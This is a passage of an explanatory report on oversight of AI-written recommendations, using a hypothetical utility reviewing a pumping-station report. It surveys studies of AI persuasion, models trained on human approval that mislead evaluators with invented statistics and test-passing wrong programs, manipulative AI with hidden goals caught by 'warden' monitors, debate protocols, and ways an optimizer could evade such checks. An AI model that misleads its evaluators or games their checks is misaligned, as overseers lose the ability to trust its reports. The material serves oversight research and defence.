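Both studies followed up with some participants, which is the closest either came to an invariance check. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 people rated the same positions again 5 to 10 months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was no longer detectable. This follow-up was not preregistered. For donations, there was no detectable difference between the AI system and the canvassers after about four and a half months.

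A small change in opinion can still change a verdict. Suppose a judge approves a proposal if her support is above 50, and a conversation raises every judge's support by 10 points. It wins over the judges who started between 40 and 50. If 4 of the 10 points remain after a month, only those who started between 46 and 50 still approve. If starting points were spread evenly, 60 percent of the judges won over would no longer approve. If only 14 percent of the effect remained, as the researchers estimated for the AI systems in the later follow-up, 86 percent would no longer approve.

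By that measure, waiting is a fairly strong check, but the utility could not expect the same result, because the follow-up surveys asked for people's opinions without showing them the conversations again. A reviewer who gets the report back after a month would reread it before giving a second verdict, so its claims would be fresh in her mind. To copy the surveys, the utility would have to ask for her view before returning the report. She might then reject a sound recommendation because she had forgotten the reasons for it.

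Fading is a poor sign of exploitation, since people forget good arguments as well as bad ones. Hackenburg and colleagues had considered whether long, rapid replies leave people too little time to find objections. If so, the AI systems' effects should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effects, but the human persuaders' effects faded at least as much. Some of the effect remained after a month, so some of the persuasion outlasts a change in the judge's state. It is unknown whether that part came from true claims, false claims or a misleading selection of claims.

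### Training on approval when the answers are known

Policy questions rarely have a known correct answer, so the conversation studies can't measure how often people reach the wrong verdict. Wen and colleagues could, because their evaluators judged short computer programs and answers to questions about stories, which were either right or wrong. To measure false approvals, they took the problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, and compared how often evaluators approved each version's answers.

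| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, AI judge trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, AI judge trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. Reduced effort doesn't explain the rise, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training, so the result doesn't depend on a few gullible people.

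*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, because accuracy rose in the one set-up they corrected and reran. They also found that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have pushed the model towards dense programs that people find hard to read.

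The critique doesn't undermine the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained than before, even with the story in front of them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

The story task is a clearer example of an exploit because of what happened when they repeated the original training. The model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time, then argued for whichever answer had that letter. If the model in the human tests behaved similarly, its arguments would have supported a wrong answer as readily as a right one, which is the standard for calling a verdict exploited. Nobody has checked whether those verdicts were also stable.

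Some of what misled the evaluators would probably survive rewording. The trained model invented statistics and quotations, picked out passages that favoured the wrong answer, and argued more consistently than before. A faithful paraphrase would keep all of these. The programs misled evaluators partly because they were hard to read, so rewriting one more clearly, without changing what it does, might make the error visible. But the wrong programs also passed all of the three to five tests that evaluators wrote for them, and they would still pass after such a rewrite.

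Time pressure may matter more than wording in the story task. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,750 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators had three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of a story. The people who established the correct answers had no time limit. Many of the false approvals might therefore have disappeared if the evaluators had judged the same answers again without hurrying, which would make these exploits fragile. More time would help the utility's reviewer less, because she has no story in which to look up the answer.

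## Which further checks could catch what invariance misses?

An invariance check keeps a report's content the same, so it can't expose an exploit in that content. The obvious remedy is to change the content and see whether the judge notices.

### Changing a fact that ought to matter

A sensitivity check on the pumping-station report changes a fact that should affect the recommendation. A colleague could lower the repaired station's stated risk of failure from 15% a year to 1%, keep everything else the same, and give this version to a second group of reviewers. If they approve replacement as often as the first group did, the reviewers are not basing their approval on the risk of failure. The colleague can run this check without knowing whether the real station needs replacing, because he only needs to know that a lower risk weakens the case for it.

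Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this idea from software engineering to language models. Alongside invariance tests, they ran tests in which a change to the input should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding an insult such as "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make a program rate the tweet as more positive. Google's commercial product made this error in 34.6 percent of cases and Microsoft's in 0.8 percent.

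They also tested BERT, an early language model that was 91.1 percent accurate at detecting whether two questions had the same meaning. When they changed a name in both questions, which should make no difference, BERT's answer changed 11.8 percent of the time. When they changed the name in only one, so that the questions no longer matched, BERT still labeled them as having the same meaning 35.1 percent of the time.

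In a contrast set, experts make small changes to a test item that usually reverse the correct answer, such as writing "three dogs" in the caption of a picture of two. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, built such sets for ten datasets, and models did up to 25 percent worse on them. Making roughly a thousand changed items took about a week of one person's work. Gardner and colleagues recommend making the changes by hand, because a program that could make them reliably would usually need to be able to do the original task.

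Developers can now run both kinds of test on AI judges with tools such as *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) and *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026). In a test on 1,000 medical conversations, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion and left the answers unchanged, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8 percent did in tests with the model Gemma, and 32.2 percent in tests with LLaMA. A small AI model wrote the reversed criteria, so faulty reversals may explain some of the failures.

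A sensitivity check should expose exploits that win approval whatever the facts are, such as an appeal to the reviewer's taste for new equipment or her loyalty to the engineers' institute.

But a judge can respond to every altered fact and still be wrong. In the earlier scoring example, a shared bias of 3 points raised a report that deserved 5 out of 10 to an 8, above the utility's threshold of 7. If a colleague changes the facts so that the report deserves only 1, its score falls to 4 and the reviewer rejects it. She passes the sensitivity check, although she was wrong to approve the original. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets have a similar limit: they can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has no others.

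Sensitivity checks also require someone to think of the right fact to change. The selective report never mentions the thirty stations that lasted, so a checker can't alter what it says about them, and a colleague who thought of adding them would already have found the flaw. If an optimizer kept whatever survived sensitivity checks, the remaining exploits would involve facts that nobody thinks to change.

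### Planting reports with known answers

The utility could also mix in reports whose conclusions it can check. If another city repaired a similar station in 1995, that city's records show whether the repair lasted twenty years. An AI system could write a report using only what engineers knew in 1995, and the reviewer could judge the report without knowing the outcome.

Suppose she reads 60 planted reports with wrong conclusions and approves 6. Her estimated rate of false approval is 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 20 percent. Even if she approved none, the true rate could be about 5 percent. Unlike the other checks, this one measures mistakes directly, so it can count exploits that survive reframing even if nobody knows how they work, as long as the planted reports contain them.

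Experiments with planted errors suggest that human reviewers miss many of them. *Keep calm and carry on*, a paper about academic publishing, describes a study that put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine errors. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none.

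AI reviewers can do better, especially in combination. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. For the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to nearly everything.

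People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages and caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. The comparison involves different tasks, but it suggests having people help look for what a report leaves out.

The error rate on planted reports may not carry over to real ones. Litvak says nobody knows how his planted errors compare with those in real papers. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests testing human judges in fields such as mathematics, where correct answers are available. The team warns that the results may not generalize to fields without such answers, and that people may have biases nobody has thought to test for.

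Optimization makes the problem worse. Suppose the reviewer catches 90 percent of obvious errors and 10 percent of subtle ones. If 80 percent of the planted errors are obvious, she catches 74 percent of them. But if training on her approval means that only 20 percent of the errors in real reports are obvious, she catches 26 percent of the real errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of shift.

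The utility can reduce this gap by using the same system to write both the real and the planted reports, with the same training and the same number of drafts. This works only if the system treats both kinds alike. If it recognizes a famous old station, or if its training included the planted cases, it may do honest work on the planted reports but not on the real ones.

### Having the same system argue the opposite

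To run the equal-force test, the utility would have one AI system write a case that a repaired station would fail within twenty years and another that it would last. Both cases would get the same data, number of drafts and length limit. The utility would then randomly assign comparable judges to the two cases.

Suppose 80 percent of the judges accept the case they read, whether it argues for failure or survival. One of the two conclusions must be false, so the system can persuade 80 percent of judges of a false conclusion. If instead 80 percent accept the case for failure and 40 percent accept the case for survival, the gap might reflect the station's condition or only a shared distrust of old equipment. The utility would need cases with known answers to tell which. It would also need about 80 judges on each side to reliably distinguish 80 percent from 60 percent.

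*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides data that can serve as an equal-force test with an answer key. In 448 sessions, a person judged whether a factual claim about COVID-19 was true, discussed it with a single AI adviser, and judged it again. The researchers randomly assigned the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to argue for the right or wrong answer. When it argued for the right answer, 74.7 percent of initially wrong judgments became right. When it argued for the wrong answer, 50.7 percent of initially right judgments became wrong.

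The adviser was more persuasive when it was right, but not by enough to make a change of mind trustworthy. Judges started out right more often than wrong, so more changes went towards the wrong answer (71) than the right one (62). The comparison is imperfect, because claims that people initially get wrong may differ from those they get right.

Refusals can make the result hard to interpret. Costello and colleagues repeated their conspiracy experiment with four newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 17.1 when arguing against. With GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.0 points even when the researchers told it to argue for the theory, mostly because it argued against it instead. This result is weak evidence about how persuasive GPT-5.2 is when it does argue for something false, though it may look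 reassuring.

In the earlier experiment that limited GPT-4o to accurate arguments, Costello and colleagues accounted for the model's refusals to argue for the theory. They compared conversations in which the model argued for the theory with only those conversations against the theory in which it would also have been willing to argue the other side. The case for the theory was still weaker, but only by 3.1 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 6.1.

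The result also depends on what the researchers measure. In the experiment with newer models, conversations against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations for a theory raised that share by 8.8 points at most, depending on the model, and even that increase could have been chance. Yet most models had moved beliefs by similar amounts in both directions. The utility should therefore measure the approval it relies on, given under the reviewer's name, rather than how convincing she finds the report.

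An optimizer could pass the check by arguing one side less well than it can, which would make the other side look as if the facts supported it. Having a different system of similar strength argue the opposing case would avoid that, but the two cases would no longer be argued by the same means.

### Letting an opponent answer

An opponent can point out what a report leaves out. If a second AI system argues for repair and has the same records, it can bring up the thirty stations that the selective report omits, so the reviewer doesn't have to suspect the omission herself.

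Rahman and colleagues compared their single adviser with debate in another 448 sessions. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, using relevant sources, and the judge could question either one. The researchers recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
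|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges, so it helped people with different starting beliefs. Its advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, though the 4.7-point difference could be due to chance. Much of the advantage comes from the adviser being wrong half the time, so a more honest adviser would have been harder to beat.

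Debate mainly helped judges keep answers that were already right. Among mainstream judges, 8.6 percent of debate sessions ended with a change from right to wrong, versus 22.9 percent of single-adviser sessions. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate. Their score on a standard error measure was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after talking to the adviser. Lower is better on this measure, and always answering "50 percent sure" scores 0.25. Still, three in ten final judgments after debate were wrong.

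Nobody had trained these debaters to win, and a trained pair might have found weaknesses that they missed. In the detective-story experiment, rhetorical tactics swayed judges even though an opponent could reply. UK AISI's sketch describes another problem, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available. An opponent can't expose that flaw, so a report that relies on such an argument could pass.

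### A second AI system that warns the judge

An adviser can also watch a conversation without taking a side. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", an AI system that reads a person's conversation with another AI system and privately warns her when it detects manipulation. The warden can't block or edit anything, so she still makes the decision.

In one study, 120 people each made four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, while talking to an AI system. In two of the four, the system had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with high fees. Half the conditions included a warden, which ran on an older, weaker model than the system it watched. People made the choice the system was steering them towards 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one.

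The warden also raised false alarms. When the other system was honest, people made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden present. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Refusing an honest coding assistant access to a folder was one of the less serious mistakes, because people who did so usually offered it the particular files it needed.

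Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If a share q of conversations is manipulative and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the warden prevents more mistakes than it causes when

35.0 × q > 8.6 × (1 − q),

which means when q is above about 20 percent. If only one conversation in ten is manipulative, each 100 conversations with a warden would have 3.5 fewer manipulated choices but about 7.7 fewer correct choices with honest systems. A city that fears a bad replacement far more than a needless delay might still want one.

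The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI systems took the human role. Wardens reduced the manipulator's success from 34.7 to 12.3 percent, and even weak ones reduced it to 13.5 percent. Warnings that explained the problem worked better than those that only mentioned a risk. But the simulated decision-makers followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so these figures are more useful for comparing wardens than for estimating how well they would protect a reviewer.

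Wachowiak and colleagues told the warden to look for signs such as false urgency, guilt and suspicious claims. It might therefore catch the open warning that colleagues will blame the reviewer for the next outage. It would be less likely to catch a calm report that makes only true statements but omits thirty stations, unless it could search the records itself. The researchers also did not train the manipulator against the warden. Such training could favour whatever the warden fails to recognize, much as training on invariance checks can favour framing-robust exploits.

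### Assuming that the judge is sometimes wrong

Geoffrey Irving has proposed a form of debate that doesn't require anyone to find the judge's mistakes. His 2025 post for UK AISI, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that she makes some and that nobody knows where. The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Their debate leads to smaller questions for the human judge, such as whether an inspection record shows corrosion.
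2. The designers assume that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, written ε.
3. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions. It may mark no more than a fraction ε of them.
4. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
5. Alice wins only if her case holds up despite the replacements.

If a false statement seems true only because the judge is wrong about a few questions, Bob can mark those questions, correct the answers and win. He can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so a true statement needs support that doesn't depend on a few answers. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement is robust to errors on a fraction ε of questions.

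Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can replace ten answers. If the case for replacing the station needs favorable answers to 60 of 100 inspection questions and has 75, it survives because Bob can reduce that number only to 65. A case with three separate lines of reasoning fails if Bob can break them all by changing one answer in each, since that takes only three replacements. The protocol would therefore block an exploit that depends on a few mistaken answers, but it would also block some sound arguments.

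Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, which makes it far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, as each question comes up, whether to mark that question. The designers can then test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. However, the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid this.

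A harder problem is deciding which questions ε is a fraction of. If it covers the questions people normally answer, trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that are rare in ordinary life. The judge could then be wrong about most of the questions in the debate while being wrong about only 1 percent of ordinary ones. Bob could also mark most of the debate's questions, which would leave Alice little to build on. If ε instead covers the questions that come up in debates, the designers can observe them, but they can't infer from the judge's record on ordinary questions that she answers 99 percent of debate questions correctly.

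Wei Dai objected in a comment on the post that nobody can measure ε by experiment when many of the questions have no correct answers to compare against. One reply suggests giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and checking how often their answers differ from the judge's. That would reveal mistakes due to haste or ignorance, but not a bias the experts share. Another reply suggests raising ε until the protocol stops producing useful work, then lowering it slightly. This finds the largest ε at which the protocol is still useful, which may be smaller than the judge's true error rate.

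Another comment raises a problem that applies to the pumping station. If Bob can choose his rule after learning what the debate is about, he can mark every question about the station, because together they are a tiny fraction of the questions engineers normally answer. No case for replacement could then win. Irving's post reports no experiments, so it is unknown how much useful work the protocol would allow.

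### Searching less for approval

The utility can also limit how hard anyone searches for drafts the reviewer will approve, so that fewer exploits reach her. In the earlier example, where the clerk's exploits score 1 point higher on average, the draft he submits is an exploit about 17 percent of the time if he picks from 50 drafts, about 6 percent if he picks from four, and about 3 percent if he writes only one.

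Choosing from fewer drafts protects against exploits that nobody has identified, because it doesn't depend on recognizing them. It lowers quality somewhat if the scores partly track merit. In this example, the best of 50 sound drafts scores about 2.2 points above average, while the best of four scores about 1.0 point above. By choosing from four drafts instead of 50, the clerk would give up roughly half the gain in score but cut the risk to about a third.

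Limits on drafts do not undo the effects of earlier training on people's approval, which can put an exploit in the first draft. The utility would therefore need to know how the developer trained the system and keep its own check results out of further training.

Little direct evidence exists on how strict such limits should be. A contractor could also write fifty drafts and declare only four, so a limit is hard to enforce unless the utility runs the system itself or can inspect its logs.

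### The checks together at the utility

The city would first write down how much weight it gives to reliability and to savings. The utility would then run the AI system itself, allow four drafts, and record them all. Different reviewers would read reworded versions of the submitted report and versions with altered facts. A second AI system with the same records would argue for repair. The utility would run the equal-force test on the first system once a year, since a full test takes too many judges to repeat for each report.

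Invented figures can illustrate how much the extra checks might add. In the earlier bad result of training, 855 sound reports and 87.5 exploits out of 1,000 approvals pass the invariance check, so 9.3 percent of passes are exploits. Suppose that 90 percent of the sound reports pass the sensitivity check and 90 percent keep the reviewer's approval after she hears the opponent, while the figures for exploits are 50 and 40 percent.

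If the two checks fail independently, about 693 sound reports and 17.5 exploits remain, so exploits make up 2.5 percent. But an exploit that gets past one check may be more likely to get past the other. If every exploit that survives the opponent also passes the sensitivity check, 35 exploits remain, or 4.8 percent. In the independent case, about 290 of the original 1,000 approvals would fail at some stage, including 207 sound ones. The city shouldn't reject those reports outright, but could treat them as undecided and pay for independent surveys, if it can afford that many.

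Planted reports can help the utility tell which of these cases applies. It could collect 60 false reports that described old stations, won approval and passed the invariance check, then put them through the other two checks. About 12 would pass both if the checks fail independently, and about 24 if they overlap completely. But cities have mostly repaired stations that looked worth repairing, so the old cases may be easier to judge than the disputed one. False reports about old stations could then pass less often than false reports about this one, and the utility can't tell from the old records how much less often.
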